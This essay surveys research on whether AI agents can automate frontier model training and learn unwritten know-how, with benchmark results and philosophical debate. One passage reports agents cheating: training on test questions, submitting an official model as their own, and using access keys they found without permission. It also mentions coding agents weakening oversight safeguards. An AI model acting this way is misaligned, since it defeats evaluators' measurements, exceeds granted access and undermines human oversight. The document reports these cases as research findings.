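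In one of these runs, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to teach a Google model to write short programs. It found a public dataset and wrote a filter to remove copies of the test problems. It then started training on 203,000 examples, which would have taken nearly 15 hours, and the run timed out at 38% after almost six. An experienced engineer would probably have timed the first hundred steps. The agent recovered well. It cut the data to 20,000 examples, traced an error message to a missing file, and had time for another round with 30,000 examples. The model went from solving none of the problems in a first check to solving 37%, and the agent's own use of Claude cost $4.62.

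The best agent in the March results used Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares its average scores with those of the official versions, which the base models' developers post-trained.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model shown examples | Trained by the best agent | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
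| Graduate science questions | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Short programs | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The third column shows scores for the same base models without further training, given a few worked examples in the prompt. Except on function calling, the agent's ten hours of training produced scores that were about the same or slightly lower. The science questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The base models scored below that because they often failed to answer in the required format. The agent raised their scores to about 25%, so most of that gain may come from learning the format rather than science.

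In three cases an agent beat the official version of a model. One agent raised Google's Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's own version. Another raised Hugging Face's SmolLM3 to 91%, against 84% for the official version. The third scored 33% on the science questions, against 31%. The agents had far less computation than the companies but an easier job. Each had to improve only one score, while an official model has to chat, write code, reason and refuse dangerous requests, all with the same parameters.

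Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, submitting a copy of the official model in place of their own, or using access keys they came across to generate training data without permission. Rank and colleagues used a language model to check for contaminated data and substituted models, and gave any run in which it detected cheating the base model's score. Such cheating would be harder to spot where nobody has decided in advance what to look for. OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, EconoTimes reports.

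Scores had been rising quickly, from 9.9 for a Claude model from September 2025 to 17.1 for one from November and 23.2 for Opus 4.6. Much stronger models have come out since. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that such abilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Agents that keep to their first plan

In an August follow-up, *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 1,338 PostTrainBench runs to see how the agents had worked. They separated execution from strategy. Execution includes fixing bugs, formatting data and adjusting settings. Strategy means the choice of training algorithm, data source and sequence of stages.

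Agents started training in 900 of the runs. They changed strategy between one training attempt and the next in only 74 of 3,557 cases, or 2.1%. The first strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began by adjusting all of the model's parameters to imitate example answers, and OpenAI's Codex usually began with a method that needs less compute and trains only a small set of parameters. Even on competition mathematics, where scores stayed close to zero, no agent changed strategy in more than about 11% of cases.

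Lim and colleagues then gave an agent using Opus 4.6 three things it might have been missing: a journal of its experiments, a library of advice drawn from open training software, and a second agent that examined each checkpoint and made suggestions. The tests used one small model and three of the benchmarks, with four GPUs instead of one.

Working alone, the agent closed 49% of the gap between the base model and the official version. With the help, it closed 75%. Removing the second agent hurt the results more than removing the journal or the library. Much of what the agent lacked was therefore practical advice that somebody could write down, or that another agent could work out from the results.

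The agent still kept to its plan. It adopted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. In one run it trained 14 versions in a row by imitation. It noted in its journal that this method had stopped helping, and it wrote a program for RL but never started it.

When a person stepped in halfway through and told the agent to switch strategies, it carried out the new one competently. It scored higher on all three benchmarks, by up to 17 points, than when it continued on its own from the same checkpoint with the same time left. Lim and colleagues conclude that the agent's weakness is in deciding to reopen a plan.

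That conclusion may be slightly too strong. The person also chose when to change strategy and which new one to try, which takes know-how too. Keeping to a mediocre plan can also be sensible when only a few hours remain, and nobody tested whether all 21 rejected suggestions would have helped. But an agent that never changes course when its score is near zero is judging its chances poorly. Meta's engineers may have made the opposite mistake with Behemoth by changing too much mid-run.

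It is not clear that newer models have fixed this. Lim and colleagues tried Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 in preliminary runs but went back to Opus 4.6 because the newer models' results varied widely between runs or were contaminated, for example by training on test questions.

### Job by job

The entries on mixing data draw partly on the earlier studies of agents that selected training examples.

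| Job | Know-how that agents show | What they replace by search | Untested in public at frontier scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Noticing that a setting is missing or neglected | A feel for good values | Choosing settings for a run that nobody can repeat |
| Mixing data | Writing sensible filters and finding usable datasets | A sense of which text is valuable | Foreseeing that a mixture will do worse in a longer run |
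| Monitoring | Spotting known problems in live runs | Very little | Deciding whether to stop when the loss spikes |
| Debugging | Repairing faults that stop the work | Guessing the cause, where reruns are cheap | Suspecting a fault that raises no alarm |
| Post-training | Building a working pipeline and improving one ability | Fine adjustment of a method | Balancing many abilities, and knowing when to change method |

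OpenAI and Anthropic may have privately tested some of what the last column lists. OpenAI's figures already come from work on frontier models. The evidence of agents' skill at full scale is strongest for monitoring. For tuning and data mixing, nearly all the public evidence comes from models that take minutes or hours to train.

That difference matters because the agents succeed by running many trials. Yi Tay's team at Reka managed with very few, but in the specialist-agent study only 45 of 1,197 trials, or about one in 27, set a new best. An agent can work this way when a failed trial takes ten minutes of computing, but not with full-scale pretraining runs, where it has the same problem as people in knowing which small experiments to trust.

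## How could an AI system learn know-how that nobody has written down?

An apprentice learns unwritten know-how by working beside someone who has it. An AI system can instead read records of past work, study experts' decisions, practise on training runs that use little compute, keep notes on its own mistakes, or try so many things that it needs less judgment. Researchers have tested versions of all five methods, mostly far below frontier scale.

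### Reading what the work leaves behind

A training team produces a lot of text that isn't meant to teach, such as run logs, code changes, chat messages and reviews of failed runs. A code change that lowers a learning rate, a message explaining it and the next day's loss curve together record a decision, its reason and its result. A company can train a model on such records or let an agent search them. People already recover know-how from such records, as Ai2 did when it found the true size of RegMix's small models in the code.

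An AI agent can ask people about know-how that was never written down. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) had an agent question a company's staff, simulated by language models, until it could describe a table of data. The agent recovered everything in 94.9% of 864 trials. Because the simulated staff could state whatever they knew, the study tested how well an agent finds scattered knowledge, but not whether it can draw out what people struggle to say.

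A harder problem is that an agent may not realise it is missing anything. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent on tasks from 25 real software projects, many of them tools for reinforcement learning and other AI work. The agent solved 19.1% of the tasks. Giving it the source code of every function that the correct solution relied on raised that rate by about a fifth. Having it also explore the project and summarise what it learned about those functions raised the rate by only about another 5%.

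One task was to set up a document search system, which converts passages and queries into lists of numbers and compares them. Other code in the project put every query into a standard template before converting it, so the passages needed the same template. No comment or document mentioned this, and the agent left the template out. It also didn't register its language model in a shared directory, so other parts of the program would use a default model without warning. The agent's code ran without errors but failed every test.

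The agent's written reasoning showed no sign that it suspected a gap, and it never searched for either convention. Someone could have worked out the first convention by comparing the code for queries with the code for passages. But the agent had no reason to compare them, just as the laser builders had no reason to ask about the length of a wire.

### Inferring rules from experts' decisions

A model can look for patterns in many expert decisions, even when the experts can't explain them. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with mathematics tutoring. They used conversations in which a primary-school pupil makes a mistake, each paired with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step guide: identify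 the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the purpose of that strategy.

Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It produced a guide with eight steps, such as acknowledging the pupil's effort and encouraging another attempt. The researchers then compared the two guides in two experiments.

In the first, GPT-4o used each guide to reply to 122 new mistakes, and scored the replies out of ten for usefulness, care and how human they sounded. Replies based on its own guide scored 0.25 points higher than those based on the experts' guide, and 0.68 points higher than replies the experts wrote.

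In the second, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics wrote the replies, some with a guide and some without. On usefulness and care, people without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts. Those with the experts' guide scored 0.43 points below, and those with GPT-4o's guide scored about the same as the experts.

The result is narrower than the study's title suggests. GPT-4o's guide made replies more caring, but neither experiment found a statistically significant gain in usefulness over the experts' guide. Some of the advantage may come from clearer writing. The experts' guide lists encouragement as one of ten possible strategies, while GPT-4o's makes it the first step, a change anyone could have made. Language models also scored the replies, and their usefulness ratings agreed only moderately with those of experienced tutors. When Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, did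 all the work, its guides didn't help.

To use this method on loss spikes, a company would need records of what engineers saw, what they did and what happened next. It might not need many, since GPT-4o's guides were unreliable after one to three conversations, but beyond a certain number, more conversations didn't improve them. However, the records would have to include different responses to spikes. Google restarted PaLM after every spike, and Microsoft AI let MAI-Thinking-1 run through its early ones, so a model couldn't learn from either record alone when to restart and when to continue. Records also don't show what would have happened if the engineers had chosen differently, so a model that imitates a cautious engineer will copy her unnecessary restarts along with the necessary ones.

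### Practising on cheap runs

In *AutoLLMResearch*, Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to choose settings for compute-heavy runs by practising on runs that need less compute. The practice itself took very little compute because the results were already in a lookup table. The agent proposes a setting, and the table returns the result in under a second. The team built the table from runs that had taken more than a million GPU-hours in total, including those behind the Step Law. It covers four tasks: choosing an architecture, the learning rate and batch size for pretraining, the settings for reinforcement learning, and the data mixture for fine-tuning.

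The agent's training had three steps:

1. **Pair cheap runs with dearer ones.** Each practice problem lists the best settings from cheaper runs and asks for settings for a more expensive one. The agent has to work out how the best choice changes with scale.
2. **Imitate successes.** The agent tries each problem 20 times, and the team keeps the attempts that find the best setting. If none does, the team cuts the end off the best attempt, gives the model the answer, and has it write a new ending that gets there. The agent then trains on all of these attempts.
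3. **Reinforcement learning.** The agent gets T tries at each problem and a reward based on all of them.

reward = −(T × best − sum of results) / (T × (best − worst))

If the best possible result is 80, the worst is 60, and three tries give 70, 78 and 79, the reward is −(240 − 227) / 60, or about −0.22. A single lucky guess after several bad ones still gives a low reward. Repeating a setting or giving an invalid one gives a reward of −1.

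Guo and colleagues then tested the agent on more expensive runs, with one to five tries each. They measured regret, the gap between the best result the agent found and the best known result, as a fraction of the range from best to worst. The untrained model, which had 4 billion parameters, averaged a regret of 0.247. Imitation alone lowered this to 0.144, reinforcement learning alone to 0.190, and the two together to 0.035.

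In one test, the agent chose a learning rate for a model with 537 million parameters and 20 billion tokens. Before training, it chose 0.0055. Afterwards, it reasoned that larger models need lower rates and that more data allows slightly higher ones, and chose 0.00195. The Step Law, a formula that Li, Zheng and colleagues fitted to a larger set of the same runs, gives about 0.0016. The agent had therefore learned roughly the same rule in words. Guo and colleagues did not include the Step Law among the methods they compared. The agent's rule probably shares the formula's weakness, since Zhou, Xing and colleagues used a different schedule and found that the best rate *falls* with more data.

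The "expensive" runs were also small. The largest pretraining test used about 12 times as much computation as the largest practice run, and MAI-Thinking-1's pretraining used nearly 50,000 times as much as that test. The team extrapolated from far fewer than 30 tasks to estimate that the agent would cut computing costs 3.6-fold over 30 tasks.

The team also tested the effect of misleading practice. For reinforcement learning, it trained the agent only on low-compute problems whose best setting was the worst one in the test. The agent did worse, but recovered quickly once the practice set included other problems. It could learn that a trend changes with scale, as long as the low-compute runs contained some evidence of the change.

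### Keeping notes from one task to the next

An agent can also save what it learns for later tasks, but it won't look up the right note if it doesn't know what it is missing. Jiang and colleagues designed PRAXIS to deal with this. The software picks important functions in a project, deletes their contents and has the agent rewrite each one from a description. It then runs the new version and the original on the same inputs and shows the agent every difference. The agent can revise its version up to three times, then writes short notes on what it learned, each with its evidence and a confidence score. PRAXIS attaches the notes to the related code, and they appear automatically whenever the agent opens that code.

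The agent solved 32.1% of tasks with practice and notes, up from 19.1%. It solved only 27.5% when the notes came from reading the code instead of practising, and 28.2% when a search system chose which notes to show. The gain was larger with GPT-5.5 as the underlying model, from 16.0% to 42.8%. On the reinforcement learning projects, which are the closest to model training, the original agent improved only from 10 to 12 of the 53 tasks.

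Bad notes can make an agent perform worse than it would with no notes. With SWE-Exp, a rival method, the agent solved 7.8% of the tasks, far fewer than it solved without notes. Jiang and colleagues blame lessons that were too general and that nobody had checked for quality. Their own method needs a correct original to compare with, which a team does not have when it tries a new training idea.

In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents both written instructions and a log to keep on PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which an agent has ten hours to improve a small model. People wrote the instructions, which included checking that training data matches the format of the test and doing a small trial before a full run. After each round, the agent had to record in the log what it had tried, why, what happened and what to do next. The average score rose from 23.2 to 26.9 with GPT-5.4,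 and from 12.1 to 19.6 with the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Much of that gain came from know-how that people had already codified, but the log and the planning rules also helped. On one of the four base models, removing them cut the score from 32.6 to 24.1. Without them, the agent had more trouble tracking which checkpoint to evaluate and which earlier fixes to reuse, and the share of its evaluation commands that failed rose from 7.6% to 19.6%. Each log covered a single ten-hour run, so the study did not test whether lessons from one project help with the next.

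### Running more experiments instead of judging better

An agent with poor judgment can still make progress if its practice runs are cheap enough that it can fail often. At $100 each, 10,000 practice runs cost $1 million, while a single full-scale run might cost $100 million and give one final result. In the specialist-agent searches, about one trial in 27 set a new best. At that rate, 10,000 practice runs would produce about 370 improvements at $2,700 each, while an improvement found at full scale would cost $2.7 billion. The rate would probably fall as the easy gains ran out, but a full-scale run would still cost a million times as much as a practice run.

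Engineers learn more from a full-scale run than its final score, because they also see weeks of loss curves, spikes and hardware faults. But each run uses only one set of choices, so they often can't tell which choice caused which result.

More trials reduce random error, but they can't correct a test that favours the wrong option. If small runs rank two data mixtures in the wrong order, as they did at Microsoft AI, doing 10,000 of them will only make a team more confident in the wrong answer. The table sorts some lessons from earlier cases by where a team could learn them.

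| Lesson | Where it shows up |
|---|---|
| Wider models need lower learning rates | Cheap runs |
| Attention scores can grow out of control | Cheap runs with a high learning rate |
| Repeated data loses value | Cheap runs, if the team shrinks its data sources to match |
| A fault strikes once in 1,000 steps | Long runs, because a short test usually ends first |
| Marin's 32-billion-parameter model needed QK-Norm | The full run, after a smaller model and a larger trial had been stable |
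| A code-heavy mixture wins on science text | About halfway through a run with 23 billion active parameters |
| Thousands of chips have to stay in step | Large clusters |

Lessons can move up this table, as the one about attention scores did once researchers could reproduce the problem in small models. An agent can now practise on that problem with little compute, but someone had to run into it at scale first.

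Limited computing power also restricts how far an AI system can replace judgment with trial and error. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this limit among the strongest objections to the idea that AI could speed up its own progress through better software alone. Agents can think of experiments much faster than chips can run them, so good judgment about which ones to run remains valuable.

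### Will missing data hold back AI research?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of examples to learn from will not hold AI back for long. It acknowledges that today's models need far more examples than people do. But it predicts that once AI systems can do AI research, they will invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. It also predicts that this method will work well outside AI research, because learning methods transfer much better than trained models. For example, the AlphaZero method mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess plays Go badly.

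Forethought expects some delay from what it calls a paradigm tax. Models learn today's techniques from millions of posts, tutorials and programs. When AI systems invent a new technique, no such material will exist for it, and a few write-ups won't be enough for models that need many examples. Unwritten know-how poses much the same problem, since the newest methods always have the least written about them. Companies could make up for the shortage by generating large numbers of worked examples. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages made the whole process take more than twice as long. In its example, two consecutive steps that would have taken four months and then one month instead take six months and then one and a half, so progress still accelerates.

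That forecast begins when AI systems can already match a company's human researchers. Forethought is less confident about how soon they will reach that level. It thinks a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, because AI systems have plenty of code to learn from but few examples of research taste.

Critics object most to this earlier stage. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the research organisation GovAI, argues that AI research consists of many skills that each take experience, from designing experiments to running huge clusters. Much of the necessary knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done, and even a very efficient learner can't learn from examples that don't exist. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC recorded and narrated their work, Reed thinks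 it would take months to collect enough data, the first attempt to use it would fail, and such delays would add up to several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, told Transformer that the work depends on scarce experts and that rushing it would "just produce slop".

Forethought replies that AI companies have full access to the work they want to automate. They can watch where an agent fails and build demonstrations, tests and practice tasks for that weakness. People can also keep doing the parts with the least data while AI systems do the rest.

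This reply is convincing for debugging, for tuning small models and for much of post-training, where a company can produce new examples in hours or days. It is less convincing for judgment about full-scale pretraining. Recording every employee's screen would not produce more full-scale runs, although people also have to learn from the same few runs.

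## Does learning this know-how require general learning ability?

People who doubt that AI will soon take over AI research often reason along these lines:

1. Training a frontier model takes know-how.
2. Some of that know-how is in no data that anyone could train an AI system on.
3. It changes with each new scale and method.
4. So a system that does this work has to learn part of it on the job, from few examples.
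5. Only a system with general learning ability can do that.

If every step of the argument holds, AI will be able to run frontier training only once it can also learn most other jobs quickly. Different writers defend different steps, and several are writing about science or intelligence as a whole.

Few people dispute that training takes know-how, though the amount depends on the model. A team that copies last year's design gets much of that know-how with the code.

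### How much of the know-how leaves no record?

Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D* about which of their tasks AI could take over. One said that much of the job was dealing with problems in large computing clusters, which a typical research paper would never mention. Another gave the example of reverse-engineering a chip's design to write faster code for it. Owen concluded that training data lacks many details of cluster work, but that it was unclear whether this was a major obstacle.

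A developer can also train a model on internal logs, code and messages, so the premise holds only for know-how that leaves no trace there either. Collins, the sociologist who studied the laser builders, and the computer scientist Simon Thorne argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026) that a great deal of know-how in science leaves no trace.

Their main example is a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of gravitational-wave detectors. Collins once sent it to a small group of physicists in the field. One reader praised its clear text and figures, but the physicists decided not to follow it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the style seemed wrong, and the paper and the journal kept citing the same few people. Someone could turn the citation pattern into a self-citation score, but it would be hard to choose a cutoff.

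Collins and Thorne think physicists learn to make such judgments mostly by talking within small, closed groups of experts that don't include language models. A model might reject the same paper because its ideas are rare in published text. But a model that followed that rule would also reject every really new idea, since at first almost nobody has written about it.

AI researchers face a similar problem when they decide which of many reported improvements to take seriously. Unlike physicists, who can't build a second detector to check a doubtful paper, they can try a new optimizer on a small model in hours. Such tests can replace some of what they would otherwise learn from colleagues' opinions.

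In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of language models to write up an invented discovery about a black hole and a neutron star ten times as heavy as the Sun. Only one or two models flagged that neutron stars cannot be heavier than about 2.5 Suns. None flagged that the pair's gravitational waves would be too low in frequency for the detector to pick up. But the prompt didn't ask the models to check the discovery, and a reader could find both faults using published physics. The result therefore looks more like a failure to check than a lack of contact with experts.

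### Is model training a matter of solving set puzzles?

Collins and Thorne accept that machines can contribute to what they call hypernormal science. Researchers in hypernormal fields, such as molecular biology, agree so completely on procedures that progress consists of solving many set puzzles. If model training is like this, their argument gives little reason to expect machines to have trouble with it.

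In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Automating AI Research* that AI mostly advances through a methodical loop in which people take a system that works, scale it up, see what breaks, fix that, and scale it up again. He put the chance that a frontier model will train its own successor without human help at about 60% by the end of 2028, and at 30% for 2027.

Part of his evidence is a test in which Anthropic's models speed up the code for training a small language model on an ordinary processor. The average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic expects a human researcher to need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

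Clark gives the earlier date a lower probability because AI research seems to need some creativity, which AI had not yet shown in a major way. He also expects the first self-trained successor to be a small model, because frontier models cost far more and depend on the hard work of many people.

The doubt about creativity has weakened since he wrote. In July 2026 someone using Anthropic's Fable model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The result also counts against Collins and Thorne's argument that language models fail on questions nobody has yet discussed in writing. They could reply that mathematics has unusually settled rules, so a machine's success there does not carry over to subjects that depend more on judgment.

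In Clark's loop, unwritten know-how could matter at the point where something breaks. His evidence is strongest for the next step, finding a fix, because most of the tests he cites have a clear score. A larger run can also go wrong without visibly failing, as happened with Microsoft AI's science-heavy data mixture, and then someone has to notice the problem before the loop can continue.

The premise that know-how changes with scale is therefore only partly true. Rules for scaling the learning rate and fixes such as QK-Norm carry over from one run to the next, but Collins and Thorne are right that new tacit knowledge keeps appearing as a field advances. A system would have to learn whatever is new in each run, which is much less than the whole craft.

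The researchers in Owen's interviews disagreed about how far automation would go. Two expected agents to carry out experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years, while two others expected only modest help, and one called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% extremely optimistic. But all eight thought coding and debugging would be easier to automate than forming hypotheses or interpreting results. One added that researchers need to write new code themselves, because writing it shows them every decision they might later have to question.

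The interviews were with eight people in 2024, and agents have since improved faster than the pessimists expected. The interviewees' predictions about the order in which agents would take on tasks have held up better. At OpenAI, agents now write code and monitor runs but still do very little high-level planning.

### Can a machine hold knowledge that nobody has put into words?

An older objection is that computers cannot have this kind of knowledge at all. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus illustrated it in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) with the example of betting on a horse race. The horse's age, jockey and past results are usually enough to choose a bet, but sometimes what matters is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just fought with the owner. A program could never finish examining every fact that might matter, but if it left some out, it would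 sometimes miss the one that decided the race. Dreyfus thought people avoid this problem by keeping such possibilities at the edge of awareness until one becomes relevant.

A faulty training run poses the same problem, since the cause could be almost anything from the data to a single chip. But a training run, unlike a horse race, can be repeated. ByteDance's OpGuard finds faults by comparing two runs that should match, which requires no judgment about what is relevant.

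Dreyfus concluded that digital computers could handle games like chess and Go only to a small extent, and everyday language not at all. He was wrong about digital computers, but he was criticizing programs that follow explicit rules. The systems that succeeded learned from examples instead.

In the late 1980s, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described everyday know-how as knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases. They accepted that a neural network might learn this without any theory of the subject. But they still worried that any set of examples fits more than one rule. People tend to agree on which rule is reasonable, and the brothers thought a network might not share that sense without human needs, emotions and a body.

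For much of model training, a system doesn't need to share our sense of what is reasonable. The best learning rate is the one that gives the lowest loss, even if it looks odd. Sharing our sense of what is reasonable matters more when a team chooses the tests that define a good model, because the standard there is what people find useful.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can already have tacit knowledge in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies. Davies used the term for a rule that nobody has stored as a statement but that still guides what a system does. He set three conditions:

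- The system's inputs and outputs must mean something.
- One internal mechanism must handle all the cases that follow the same pattern, such as every question about where the Eiffel Tower is. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would not qualify.
- Those inputs must share a feature inside the system that sets off this mechanism.

Davies thought neural networks failed the last condition. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases share no identical feature. Budding replies that similar representations are enough. Language models turn words with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, which the same mechanism can then process.

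Budding's evidence comes from a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a small part of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then usually gave answers consistent with the new location even when the question was reworded, and most of its answers about unrelated facts stayed the same. She calls the evidence preliminary. Other researchers later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so it is unclear where the model stores the fact.

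This work is about facts like the location of a tower, and provides little evidence about practical skill. But it weakens one reason for thinking that machines can't have tacit knowledge. A network can act on a rule that nobody has written into it, so knowledge doesn't have to be put into words before a network can hold it, though the network still needs something to learn it from.

### How few examples are too few?

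A hypothetical device has ten features, each of which can be right or wrong. If the device works only when all ten are right, and a failure doesn't show which are wrong, the builder could need 1,024 attempts. If each correct feature independently raises a score, eleven attempts are enough, one to start with and one to test a change to each feature.

The TEA laser was closer to the first case, and model training is usually closer to the second, because every run produces a loss value. But a score isn't always enough. The Glasgow physicists got a number from every sapphire measurement and still failed for weeks, because each attempt was slow and they didn't know how good their crystal was. Small training runs are quick, and scaling laws indicate what loss to expect. Full-scale runs are slow, so the argument about few examples still largely applies to them.

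A narrow system can sometimes acquire judgment through practice alone. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes an old dispute about how anyone can search for something without already knowing what it is. Polanyi thought the searcher needs a tacit sense of the answer. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon replied that the searcher only needs a way to produce candidates and test whether each one is a solution.

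DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaProof, which proves theorems, work much as Simon described. A neural network proposes moves or proof steps, exact rules check the result, and reinforcement learning uses the outcome to improve the network. Chuma and colleagues point out that Polanyi was partly right too, because the network also stores knowledge about which options are promising. The systems use this knowledge to decide where to search, but nobody can put it into words. Two of the researchers work for a company that sells memory hardware based on the group's ideas.

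So a system can develop tacit judgment without being able to learn other jobs. But AlphaGo needed an enormous number of games to develop its judgment, and nobody can practise on that many frontier runs. Narrow learning of this kind works for the parts of training that small runs can imitate.

People also see very few frontier runs, and they cope partly by drawing on what they already know, as Yi Tay did at Reka. General learning ability is about learning in unfamiliar domains. For a system trained on the field's papers and a developer's own records, the next run would be a new case in a familiar domain.

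This makes the last premise, as it stands, the weakest of the five. A defender could reply, as Forethought's work on data shortages suggests, that a method for learning quickly from a few training runs would probably work in other fields too. Fast learning in this field and general learning ability might then develop together, even if large-scale model training requires only the first.

### Three claims that people often run together

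Someone who says that AI "lacks the tacit knowledge" to train frontier models may mean that it can't learn new things quickly, that it doesn't know enough to begin with, or that it isn't part of the group that shares this knowledge. Different evidence bears on each of these claims.

| The know-how needs | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| A general learner | Systems with full records and plenty of small-scale practice keep failing at each new scale, until AI learns faster in every field | A system trains a frontier model unaided but is still slow to learn unfamiliar jobs |
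| Broad prior knowledge | A system does much worse at training models when its developers leave hardware and numerical computing out of its education | A search program that knows nothing about neural networks does as well |
| Membership of a community | Agents with all of a company's records fail where new employees succeed by talking to colleagues | Agents do as well from the records alone |

There is already some evidence on the role of prior knowledge. Search programs are good at tuning a fixed list of settings, but it took an agent to notice that Andrej Karpathy's code was missing a setting.

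Collins's own career bears on the claim about community. He is not a physicist, but after 45 years among gravitational-wave researchers he has twice passed tests in which he had to answer questions as one of them would. Collins and Thorne still think he lacks something that physicists get from their earlier training, and that a language model placed in the same group would lack it too. They count emails and text messages as part of a group's conversation once its members know each other. An AI company already has its employees' messages on its servers, so it could give agents much of the conversation, though not what people say in person.

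A test of unstated knowledge has to use new questions. In April 2025 Collins and Thorne gave 20 language models a new version of a well-known puzzle in which a game-show contestant picks one of three boxes, hoping for a car and not a goat. In the new version, the players have survived an apocalypse. Every model gave the standard advice for winning the car. All ten people whose answers the researchers kept considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. The researchers set aside four other replies, two of them because they gave no reasons. They also predicted that models would soon get this puzzle right because people would write about it, so only a correct answer to a fresh puzzle would count against their theory.

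Researchers have begun to build such tests for science. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) describes measuring whether agents that reproduce astronomy papers can recover steps the papers leave out. The same method would suit model training, where a test could give an agent a published recipe with one important detail removed and score whether it notices and fills the gap. Georgescu and Narayanamurti propose training one model only on what worked in a field and another on the failures as well, then giving both the same test. AI developers are well placed to try this, because they have records of their own failed runs.

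Clark thinks that if no frontier model has trained its successor by the end of 2028, that will reveal a fundamental deficiency in current methods. But it might also mean that companies lacked the chips or chose to keep people in charge. Success could be just as hard to interpret if the system was also good at learning unfamiliar jobs. A more direct test would prevent the system from carrying anything over from one training experiment to the next. If it could still train a good successor, that would show it did not need to learn on the job.
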